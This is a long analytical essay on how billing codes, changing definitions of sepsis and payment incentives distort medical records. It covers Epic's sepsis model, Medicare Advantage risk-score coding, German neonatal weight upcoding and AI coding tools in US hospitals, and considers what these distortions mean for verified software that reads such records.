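Software developers also need a definition of sepsis, because a prediction model learns from past patients labelled as having sepsis or not. In 2021, 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems used record software from Epic Systems. Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated about every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold set by the hospital.

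*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which had a co-author who worked for Epic, describes the first version of the model as a regression formula built on data from three health systems. The formula's inputs included vital signs, laboratory results and medications. The paper does not report how Epic decided which past patients had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who evaluated the model, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's words, the model predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

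Billing codes thus determined who counted as a sepsis patient, and clinicians' orders determined when they counted as one. If coders in the three health systems missed the same share of cases as those in Rhee and colleagues' study, the training data would have labeled about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis as not having it.

Evaluations of the model usually report the AUROC, another name for the C-statistic from the Alberta study, on which guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. Bennett and colleagues, who also used codes to define sepsis, found 0.73 in Colorado. A Michigan team led by Andrew Wong used mainly clinical criteria in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model sent alerts for 18 percent of 38,455 hospital stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. One of the study's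 two definitions of sepsis still relied on a diagnosis code, backed by abnormal measurements.

Some of the difference between these scores comes from differences between the hospitals, not the definitions. When researchers later tested the same version in four health systems using only the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that the model had learned to follow clinicians. It recalculated the model's performance at Michigan using scores from different parts of the hospital stay. With all scores up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62. When scores from after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment were also removed, it was 0.47, slightly worse than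 guessing. A model that takes antibiotics as an input, and learns from cases dated by antibiotic orders, will naturally do best once a doctor has already acted, though prediction is also harder for any model early in a stay, when less information is available.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes as its target, and each health system trains it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. It outperformed the first version at every site. Its AUROCs were only slightly lower, from 0.80 to 0.90, when based on scores from before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis. False alarms are still common. With thresholds set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to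 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Those thresholds ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 in Atlanta, so a score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the one trained on billing codes.

Billing codes can also distort the evidence that such a model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study that used billing codes to identify sepsis patients. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 percent lower after the hospital introduced alerts based on the first version. If the alerts led staff to recognise and code milder cases, the death rate would have fallen for the same reason as in the example of the 140 coded patients.

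### A fixed specification with a changing subject

Suppose a hospital specifies that at least one in ten of the patients its program flags must have sepsis. With F for the set of flagged visits and S for the set of visits with sepsis, the requirement is

(number of visits in both F and S) / (number of visits in F) ≥ 0.10

The formula stays the same whichever definition of sepsis the hospital uses, but the definition can decide whether the program satisfies it. In the Massachusetts study, Epic's second version flagged about 42,100 visits at a threshold of 9. Under Sepsis-3, 11.4 percent of the flagged visits had sepsis, so the program meets the specification. Under Medicare's rule, only 2,366 of all the visits in the study counted as sepsis. Even if the program had flagged every one of them, they would make up only 5.6 percent of the flagged visits. The maximum under the CDC's definition is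 9.2 percent, so the same alerts cannot meet the specification under either Medicare's rule or the CDC's definition.

A proof about coded records has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Take the rule "if the record has a sepsis code, start the sepsis treatment steps". A solver can prove that a program always obeys this rule, and the proof would have been equally valid in 2009 and 2014. But by 2014 the rule would have applied to about 63 percent more patients than in 2009, many of them probably less ill. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* reports concerns that Medicare's treatment steps lead to unnecessary antibiotics and too much intravenous fluid. A hospital that had shown that the steps were safe for the patients coded in 2009 would have had no such evidence for the patients added later.

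A new definition changes which actual conditions x count as sepsis, while new coding habits change P(r given x), the link from condition to record. Rhee and colleagues kept the definition fixed and found that this link had changed a great deal in five years. The definition changed in 2016, and Medicare's quality reports still use a different one from most research.

Naming the definition in the specification, as in "sepsis according to Sepsis-3", would make the intended meaning clear, but doctors could still diagnose by the older rule, and the codes would then reflect that rule. A monitor that counts codes would not reveal the problem, because a 10 percent rise in sepsis codes over last year would not show whether more people were ill. In the American data, a steady count would have described the patients better.

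### Measured criteria instead of codes

The specification could use measurements instead of the code, as Rhee and colleagues' rule shows. A program can check for a blood culture, four days of antibiotics and a doubled creatinine level without a medical coder, and the rule's results were much more stable over time than the codes.

The rule still depends on clinicians' judgement, because staff draw blood cultures and continue antibiotics when they suspect an infection. Most of its false positives were patients whose doctors had suspected an infection that the reviewers later ruled out, or whose organs were not affected enough to meet Sepsis-3. The rule is better at detecting suspected sepsis than actual sepsis, since its PPV rose from 70 to 88 percent when the reviewers asked only whether clinicians had suspected an infection alongside organ dysfunction.

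A sepsis count based on clinical measurements also depends on which tests doctors order. Rhee and colleagues treated missing laboratory results as normal, so a patient whose creatinine nobody measured could not meet the sepsis criteria through kidney failure. They left lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, out of their main trend because doctors were testing for it more often every year. When they included it, the flat trend became a rise of 3.5 percent a year. Medicare's reporting rule has since required both lactate tests and blood cultures for patients with sepsis, so a policy change can affect counts based on measurements as well as those based on codes.

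The antibiotics cause a more basic problem for a safety proof. If the specification demands that every patient with sepsis receive antibiotics, the requirement is true by definition, because the clinical rule does not count a patient who received none as having sepsis. A solver would confirm it even for a hospital that never looked for sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their evaluation of Epic's second version. The evaluation left out any patients with untreated sepsis, who are the ones an alert could help most.

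The four-day requirement also rules out using the definition at the bedside, since treatment has to start within hours. Sepsis-3 can be applied sooner, but it too needs someone to suspect an infection. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and so help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small at their sites.

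A hospital could avoid the word "sepsis" in its specification. For example, it could require the program to call a doctor whenever a patient's systolic blood pressure falls below 90 or their lactate reaches 4, and leave the doctor to decide whether an infection is the cause. This guarantee is narrower than detecting sepsis, but its meaning doesn't depend on how a consensus conference or a payer defines the condition. Missing information is also easier to handle. A missing lactate result leaves an empty field, so the specification can require the program to request the test, whereas a missing sepsis code looks the same as the absence of sepsis. Many alerts would be for patients with bleeding or dehydration instead of sepsis, but a doctor would usually want to see them too.

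## Medicare Advantage: when diagnoses set the payment

Sepsis codes became much more common while payment rules rewarded hospitals for recording severe illness, but awareness campaigns ran at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise was due to money. The effect of money is easier to see in Medicare Advantage, where many diagnoses have a published price. Private insurers in this programme cover people who could otherwise have traditional Medicare, under which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual review by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counts 34.9 million enrollees in 2025, 55 percent of those eligible, and projects $615 billion in payments to the plans for 2026.

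### How a diagnosis becomes money

Medicare pays a plan a fixed amount for each member, however much care the member uses:

payment = base rate × risk score

The base rate depends on the plan's bid and on a maximum for the county. The risk score estimates how much the member will cost relative to the average person in traditional Medicare, who scores 1.0. Without the score, insurers would lose money on sick members and have a strong reason to avoid them.

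To calculate the score, CMS starts with a coefficient for the member's age, sex and circumstances and adds another for each qualifying group of diagnoses. If a member has several codes from the same family, such as two stages of kidney disease, only the most severe one counts. CMS then divides the sum by a factor that corrects for the general rise in scores in traditional Medicare, and cuts the result by 5.9 percent because private plans record more diagnoses. Each year's payment is based on the previous year's diagnoses, so a lifelong condition must be coded again every year to count.

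A 67-year-old woman who lives at home and is not on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, has a coefficient of 0.330 for her age and sex. A code for type 2 diabetes adds 0.166, according to a coding guide from Banner Health Network. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps this model for 2027 and sets the correction factor at 1.079. This example uses an invented base rate of $12,000 a year.

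| | Without the diabetes code | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.166 |
| Sum | 0.330 | 0.496 |
| Divided by 1.079 | 0.306 | 0.460 |
| Reduced by 5.9 percent | 0.288 | 0.433 |
| Payment for the year | $3,456 | $5,196 |

One code raises the payment by half, or $1,740. Many codes add more, and MedPAC puts the average at about $3,400 a year for the 20 most common groups of diagnoses in private plans. A proof that the payment program adds the coefficients correctly would hold whether or not the woman has diabetes.

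Plans also compete through their codes, because a higher score gives them more money for extra benefits such as dental care. MedPAC compares hypothetical plans that serve the same people at the same cost. If one plan raises its average score from 0.97 to 1.03 by coding more, its budget for extra benefits rises from $15 to $52 per member per month. A plan with a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating would have $49. Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner, said the system "creates irresistible incentives to play the game", according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts curb costs*.

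### How plans add codes

A diagnosis counts towards payment if it comes from a hospital stay, an outpatient visit or a face-to-face appointment, and the medical record supports it. Plans are allowed to search for every code that meets these requirements, and they have several ways to do so.

In a chart review, a plan pays nurses or medical assistants to reread members' notes for diagnoses that doctors left off their claims. Some plans and vendors use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in revenue. MedPAC found 9.0 million diagnosis groups in the 2022 data that came only from chart reviews, and they brought the plans about $24 billion in 2023. Several lawsuits allege that plans used these reviews to find codes to add but did not check the codes they had already submitted. Even if every added code is correct, a review that looks only for omissions leaves false codes in place, so the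 total can only rise.

Diagnoses also come from health risk assessments, in which a clinician reviews a member's health at an annual check-up or on a home visit that the plan arranges. These assessments were the only source of 5.7 million diagnosis groups in 2022, worth about $15 billion. Home visits accounted for about a fifth of that money. Some assessments rely on patients' own reports, so they can produce codes for conditions that ended years ago.

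Plans also prompt doctors to record diagnoses. An insulin prescription suggests diabetes, for example, so a plan that finds a prescription but no diabetes code can send the doctor a form listing the suspected diagnosis. Some plans pay doctors for each completed form or each diagnosis. The incentive is probably stronger in practices that receive a share of the plan's revenue. MedPAC cites a study by Meyers and colleagues (2025) of patients whose primary care doctor joined a corporate practice. The patients' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five. They did not use correspondingly more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise, although one would expect them to if the patients had become sicker.

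All these methods can be lawful. A plan breaks the rules when it submits diagnoses it knows the record does not support. Violations are hard to detect from outside the plan, because a false code looks the same as a correct one in the payment data.

### Measuring the extra codes

Sicker or healthier people may prefer private plans to traditional Medicare, so comparing the average scores of the two groups would not show how much of the difference comes from coding. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by using averages for whole counties. Suppose that everyone in a county would average 1.00 under traditional coding. If a tenth of them move to private plans that code in the same way, the county's average stays at 1.00, whoever moves. If the plans' coding adds 10 percent to their scores, the county's average rises to about 1.01. Geruso and Layton could therefore estimate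 the effect of coding from how county averages changed as private plans grew. The estimate would be wrong if private plans grew fastest where people were getting sicker.

UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) reports that members of private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The scores were highest in the plans most closely integrated with doctors, such as physician-owned plans.

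MedPAC uses a simpler method. It compares people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. This difference was 17 percent in 2023 and 14 percent in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10 percent for 2026. The 5.9 percent cut does not fully offset the projected 10 percent, since 1.10 × 0.941 is 1.035. MedPAC estimates that the remaining excess, about 4 percent, will cost Medicare $22 billion in 2026.

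News reports more often cite MedPAC's total of $76 billion, which is how much more Medicare pays private plans than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. Most of that comes from favourable selection, in which people who cost less than their scores predict are more likely to join private plans.

Insurers dispute these estimates. Buck's *MedPAC* (2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the private plans, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. An industry statement quoted in Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* says that MedPAC's figures misrepresent spending and leave out the programme's value to patients. MedPAC's method does assume that demographically similar groups are equally healthy, though adding more characteristics changed its results only slightly.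 Its projections have also been unstable. The estimate for 2025 fell from 16.4 to 12.5 percent when newer data arrived (Georgetown CHIR, *The Game(ing) isn't Over*).

The best evidence that private plans and traditional Medicare differ more in their codes than in their patients comes from comparing codes with laboratory results. According to MedPAC, Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that private plans reported obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare and stage 3 kidney disease 56 percent more often. Oseran and colleagues (2025) used laboratory data and medical records and found that diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. The size of the coding difference is uncertain, but even Buck's preferred estimate is above zero.

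### The case that traditional Medicare undercodes

Defenders of the plans often argue that their records are more complete, because traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure and so gives them little reason to list every diagnosis. MedPAC accepts that this causes part of the difference. A code is often missing only because nobody had a reason to enter it, as in Alberta, where busy coders left out most cases of hypertension.

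However, complete coding can still lead to overpayment, because CMS calculates the coefficients from traditional Medicare's incomplete records. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have diabetes. People with diabetes cost $11,000 a year and people without it cost $8,000, so the group costs $8.6 million. Doctors in traditional Medicare code only 100 of the 200. The people with the code average $11,000, and the 900 without the code average about $8,333, because 100 of them have diabetes. CMS uses those two averages as its prices, which produce the correct total for traditional Medicare.

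Suppose a private plan covers an identical group and correctly codes all 200. It receives $11,000 each for the 200 and $8,333 each for the other 800, about $8.87 million in all. That is 3 percent too much, although every code is true. A plan can therefore be overpaid without upcoding, and an audit could find nothing wrong with it.

Traditional Medicare's records also contain unsupported diagnoses, and insurers can argue that these make the payment per code too low. If a fifth of the people with a diabetes code there do not have diabetes, the average extra cost per code is roughly $2,400 instead of $3,000. A plan that may submit only well-supported codes would receive about $2,400 extra for each patient who costs $3,000 extra. CMS announced an allowance for this difference in documentation standards in 2012 but decided in 2023 not to use it in its audits.

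Both arguments show that a code's price is right only if the people using the code record diagnoses the same way as the people whose records were used to set the price. Similarly, an error rate measured in one hospital may not hold in another.

### Unsupported codes and enforcement

The inspector general of the US health department has audited diagnosis codes that seemed especially likely to be wrong. MedPAC reports that in audits of at least 30 plan contracts, medical records did not support 70 percent of these codes. Because the auditors chose suspicious codes, 70 percent is not the error rate for all diagnoses. In these audits, acute stroke codes that appeared on one doctor's record but on no hospital record were wrong 96 percent of the time, generally because the patient had had a stroke in the past, which carries no extra payment. A treatment program that reads such a code in a patient's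 record could treat an old stroke as a new one.

Prosecutors have pursued some insurers under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government. *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), a fact sheet from the American Hospital Association, refers to a March 2026 settlement in which Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million. The association is itself in a dispute with insurers over hospital bills. HMP Global Learning Network mentions a $556 million settlement involving Kaiser Permanente and federal investigations of other major plans. In May 2026 Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare, alleging that it had defrauded the state's Medicaid programme of $100 million. These sums do not show how many codes were false, because the settlements ended cases without a trial and the lawsuit is an allegation.

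### Hospitals and newborns

Prices have also changed records outside Medicare Advantage. Leemore Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, studied pairs of the diagnosis-related groups that set Medicare's hospital payments. Both groups in a pair covered the same main diagnosis, but the better-paid one was for patients who had complications or were over 69. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age criterion and recalculated the prices, which widened the price gap within many pairs. The reform changed prices substantially for 43 percent of Medicare admissions.

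Hospitals responded mainly by coding more patients into the groups whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did this the most. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with those diagnoses or treated them more intensively.

Payment rules can distort recorded measurements as well as judgements about complications. Hendrik Jürges and Juliane Köberlein (2015) studied German birth weights in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* German hospitals receive more for treating premature babies who weigh less than certain thresholds, such as 1,500 grams. If staff recorded weights honestly, about as many should fall just above a threshold as just below it, but after the 2003 payment reform too many fell just below. Jürges and Köberlein estimated that hospitals had shifted at least 12,000 babies into a lower weight class and gained over €100 million.

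Staff were more likely to lower a baby's recorded weight at thresholds where the payment rose more steeply. They were also more likely to do so for babies who would need expensive treatment, and less likely for babies with a poor chance of survival. Researchers therefore could not correct the data by assuming that the errors were random.

Recording a 1,510-gram baby's weight as 1,490 grams is a tiny error that would hardly affect a drug dose. But a program that starts a treatment for babies under 1,500 grams would wrongly treat this one. The average error in recorded weights could be very small even if the errors were concentrated around the thresholds that decisions depend on.

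### An error rate that depends on the rule

These cases show that P(r given x), the link from condition to record, also depends on what people expect to happen when they enter a code. Write d for the rule that turns records into payments or treatment decisions. The risk calculation from the first section then becomes

risk of d = sum over all x and r of P(x) × P(r given x, d) × h(x, r)

where h(x, r) again marks the actions that endanger a patient. Developers who measure code accuracy before deployment learn P(r given x) under the old rule. If they combine it with the new rule's actions, they get the risk of a system in which the rule has changed and nobody has reacted.

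With invented figures for 1,000 patients, the change might look like this:

| | Before the code affects payment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition who have the code | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Patients without the condition who have the code | 18 of 900 | 54 of 900 |
| PPV | 82% | 64% |

Paying by diagnosis has made the record better for some purposes and worse for others. A program that withholds a dangerous drug from patients with the code now misses 5 patients instead of 20. A program that starts a risky treatment in patients with the code now gives it to 54 people who do not need it, up from 18. Error rates measured before the payment change would be wrong for both programs.

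Rewards other than money can also affect coding. If a program approves an expensive drug only for patients with a certain code, a doctor who thinks a patient needs the drug has a reason to enter that code. The doctor may be right about the patient, but the code will no longer mean what it meant in the validation study.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with safety specifications. Developers often replace a concept that is hard to define, such as harm, with a proxy that is easier to measure. The proxy may track the concept well until someone optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They are mainly concerned about an AI system that satisfies the specification in an unintended way. In Medicare Advantage, the program can be a simple sum and the people who supply its inputs do the optimising,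 so a verifier that examines only the program will not find the problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give an example of people's behaviour undermining a safety assessment. A self-driving car might pass a million miles of tests, but the result could stop being valid if other drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them. By the same reasoning, the world model for a program that reads medical codes should include how doctors, coders and insurers respond.

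That is difficult. A sound over-approximation could assume that people may enter any code that benefits them, but codes that trigger a benefit would then give almost no information about the patient. A tighter model would require evidence that some false codes are not worth entering, either because someone is likely to detect them or because the gain is too small.

### Audits

How well an audit deters false codes depends on how much money it can recover. For payment years up to 2017, CMS audited about 5 percent of contracts a year, sampled 201 members from each and reclaimed money only for those members. If a plan with 100,000 members adds a false code worth $3,400 to one member's record, the chance that an audit includes that member is 0.05 × 201 / 100,000, or about 1 in 10,000, so the expected repayment is about 34 cents.

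If CMS applied the sample's error rate to the whole contract, the expected repayment would rise to 5 percent of $3,400, or $170. If it also audited every contract every year, plans would on average repay the full $3,400 and gain nothing from false codes. CMS adopted the first change in a 2023 rule and announced in May 2025 that it would audit all contracts. But the insurer Humana sued, and a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025 because CMS had not followed the required procedure. CMS has filed a notice of appeal. This calculation leaves out the risk of prosecution for plans that knowingly submit false codes.

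More recent audits also cover a narrower group of members. For 2019, CMS is checking only the 10% of each contract's eligible members whose scores it expects an audit to reduce most. This finds errors efficiently but gives a poor estimate of how common they are among other members. Like any chart review, these audits also miss well-documented misdiagnoses.

### Changing what a code is worth

The 5.9 percent cut doesn't require judging individual codes, but it is the same for every plan. A plan that codes like traditional Medicare gets 94 percent of the score it should have, while one that codes 20 percent more heavily gets about 113 percent. Among the ten largest insurers, coding in 2024 ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above. CMS still judged the uniform cut sufficient for 2027. It expected coding trends to raise private plans' scores by another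 2.45 percent that year (CMS, 2026).

MedPAC has suggested larger payment cuts for groups of plans that code more heavily. This would be fairer, but a plan near the boundary between two groups would gain by staying just below it, much as German hospitals gained from birth weights just below a threshold.

CMS can also exclude diagnoses from sources it does not trust. From 2027 it will generally exclude diagnoses from chart reviews that a plan has not linked to a particular visit or service. Plans submitted 88.8 million such records for 2024 payments, and CMS could not match about 85 percent of them to any visit, even when it compared only basic details such as the patient, the provider and the approximate date. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, supported limits on these records but objected to the combined effect of the proposed payment changes. Other commenters said technical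 problems would prevent plans from linking some valid diagnoses, and CMS made an exception for members who switch insurers.

One commenter warned that plans could keep much of the money by linking the same diagnoses to visits. CMS replied that it wanted the rule to improve the data and was not aiming for a particular effect on scores. A link would at least give auditors a visit to check. MedPAC would also exclude diagnoses that appear only in health risk assessments. That would remove some true diagnoses along with the false ones, so a treatment program should not assume that a patient lacks a condition because the diagnosis was excluded.

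Another remedy is to reduce the reward for the codes that are easiest to manipulate, as Michael Geruso recommended in UT Austin's account. CMS did this for diabetes after private plans reported diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare, and diabetes without complications less often. It gave both the same coefficient, so either code would add 0.166 to the score of the woman in the payment example. This removed the kind of incentive that Medicare had strengthened in 1988. The drawback is that a plan receives no more for a diabetic patient with failing kidneys than for one without complications, unless another code raises the score.

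This change was part of a new payment model that CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. MedPAC estimates that the coding difference in 2024 would have been about 9 percent under the new model alone and 18 percent under the old one. According to HMP Global Learning Network, some commissioners called the model a blunt tool that also penalises smaller and more compliant insurers. MedPAC's figures suggest that the model was fairly well targeted. It reduced the difference by 11.5 percentage points for insurers that had coded 20 to 25 percent above traditional Medicare, and by less than 2 points for those that had coded below it.

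But these figures come from the first year, and plans have had little time to adapt. When CMS phased in an earlier revision, coding intensity grew faster between 2014 and 2015, and MedPAC says its projection for 2026 does not explicitly allow for such a response. For the same reason, developers of a treatment program would have to measure code accuracy again after clinicians had learned how the program uses the codes. They would also need to check the codes against data that nobody has a reason to alter. Prescriptions and laboratory results could expose the extra codes in Medicare Advantage because they did not affect the plans' payments. German birth weights could have served the same purpose until 2003.

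## AI-written notes and codes in US hospitals, 2023 to 2026

Medicare Advantage insurers gain when a member's record lists more diagnoses, so they pay staff to search charts for missing ones. But extra diagnoses on a hospital bill cost these insurers money and benefit the hospital. Hospitals have long employed people to find such diagnoses, and many now also use AI tools that write notes and propose codes. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, warned in September 2026 that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

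### Scribes and coding software

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and turns it into a draft note, which the clinician is supposed to check. Coding software then searches the note and the rest of the chart for diagnoses to put on the bill. Many coders already use programs that suggest codes, and newer programs may assign codes without a coder, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office.

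The software can draw on material that nobody discussed during the visit. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) describe programs that scan notes, laboratory results and lists of past problems, and propose diagnoses that would move the patient into a group for which the hospital is paid more. A coder has to go by the clinician's words and cannot turn a low blood count into a diagnosis, but software can point out the count to the doctor, who can then add the diagnosis to the note.

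In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. Wennberg and colleagues cite an autumn 2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospital organisations, in which 60 percent were already testing or had fully deployed AI scribes and 45 percent were doing the same with software that assigns codes by itself.

GAO found few independent studies of accuracy. It mentions one developer's report that its software coded with more than 95 percent accuracy at a health system with five hospitals. If 95 percent of individual codes are right and the errors are independent, a stay with ten codes would have all ten correct about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The 95 percent figure also depends on what the developer compared the codes with. If the standard was a human coder's choice, software that copied the Alberta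 coders' omissions would score well while missing most cases of kidney disease.

### Postpartum anaemia

Claims data from the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, whose plans cover over 100 million Americans, provide the most detailed evidence that coding is changing faster than patients are. Wennberg and colleagues, working with the insurers' data firm, studied claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the other hospitals.

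The researchers used maternity stays to compare diagnoses with treatment. Heavy bleeding after a birth can cause anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells that can leave a woman weak, dizzy or short of breath. The code for this anaemia, D62, can move her stay into a better-paid group. Doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion, which is easy to find in claims. The table compares hospitals where the code's share of maternity stays grew by more than 30 percent with hospitals where it did not.

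| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-rising hospitals: anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-rising hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Use of the code tripled at the fast-rising hospitals, with only about one extra transfusion for every 21 extra codes. But these hospitals had started at half the others' rate of about 8 percent. If 8 percent was correct, roughly half of the increase made up for earlier undercoding and the rest was excess. Nobody has shown that it is correct, and choosing hospitals by their growth tends to pick those with unusually low starting rates.

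An audit provides more direct evidence of false codes. One Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer examined a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. The share of its maternity admissions given the code had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The insurer and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20 percent of the coded cases met established clinical criteria for postpartum anaemia. Wennberg and colleagues do not give the criteria or the number of charts reviewed, and the hospital system is a poor guide to others because it was such an extreme outlier.

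Suppose a program at that hospital system delays clot-preventing drugs for any new mother with the anaemia code, because she may still be bleeding. It would have delayed them for 29 of every 1,000 women in 2022 and 235 of every 1,000 in 2024. If the audited charts were typical, at least 188 of those 235 women did not meet the criteria. As with the sepsis rule, the program's proof would have been valid in both years.

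Hospital staff object to judging the diagnosis by whether the patient had a transfusion. Gale's *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (2026) quotes Keisha Downes, an executive at Beth Israel Lahey Health, calling a transfusion "one possible intervention, not the diagnostic threshold". Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association notes in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors manage many cases with iron, other medication or observation. In RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, the documentation specialist Cheryl Ericson explains that under US rules a secondary diagnosis counts if it required evaluation, treatment, tests, extra nursing or a longer stay. She adds that safety measures introduced after a 2019 report may have made staff more alert to bleeding, but concedes that some hospitals may over-report the diagnosis.

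A woman can have anaemia without needing a transfusion, but this argument explains individual cases better than the overall trend. A real tripling of anaemia should have led to many more transfusions unless nearly all the new cases were mild. The argument also does not explain why codes failed the audit, which used clinical criteria. Still, many of those codes may have been correct under the coding rules, since a coder needs only the doctor's written diagnosis.

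### Cost estimates and the link to AI

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, published two separate sets of cost estimates in 2026. In March, its *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* estimated that about $663 million in spending on hospital stays may be tied to AI coding tools, and linked at least another $1.67 billion in outpatient spending to more aggressive coding. The postpartum anaemia code alone added an estimated $22 million. Wennberg and colleagues give that figure as the total for their whole study period, but the association's article gives it as the cost of one year.

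In September the association estimated that more intense coding of hospital stays had cost its member companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary conditions accounted for $653 million of this (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. The September figure covers a different period from the March estimates and uses a different baseline, so it neither adds to them nor updates them.

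The analysts inferred the role of AI, since an ordinary insurance claim does not show whether a person or a program proposed a code. For the March study, they looked for hospitals where complex coding had jumped, noted that the jumps coincided with the spread of the tools, and reviewed hospitals that had announced their use of AI or whose vendors had announced it. At one such hospital, complexity rose 6.7 percent after the announcement, compared with 0.9 percent at other facilities in the same state. A single hospital is weak evidence, and announcements are only a rough guide to use, because a hospital may announce a contract that covers only a few clinics or use a tool without announcing it.

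The association's own staff acknowledge that there may be other causes. Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, accepted that some of the extra coding may be correct but thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

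Vendors' advertising suggests that hospitals buy the tools partly to raise income. Wennberg and colleagues list a case study in which SmarterDx credits its software with finding $11.3 million a year in new revenue for McLaren Health Care, and another in which Arintra reports a 5.1 percent rise in revenue at Mercyhealth. Neither figure shows whether patients had the conditions added to their records.

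### Two studies of scribes in clinics

Doctors bill office visits by level, with the top levels for long or complex visits. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* analysed claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones.

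Scribes may explain only a small part of this. The study had no comparison group, and most adoption came near the end of the period. The billing rules also changed in 2021 to base the visit level on the difficulty of the medical decision or the total time, with less weight on the amount of history and examination the doctor records. Visit levels were rising elsewhere too. In an earlier analysis by Trilliant Health, the second-highest level rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of established patients' visits to physician offices between 2018 and 2023.

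In a study published in January 2026, UCSF researchers compared physicians known to use a scribe with physicians who did not. The study covered nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025, and 698 of the physicians adopted a scribe. The researchers measured output in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price a doctor's services. Adopters generated 5.8 percent more units per week than non-adopters, worth about $3,044 a year per physician, and handled 2.8 percent more visits. That works out to about 3 percent more units per visit (1.058/1.028), so roughly half of the gain came from extra visits and the rest from a higher value per visit.

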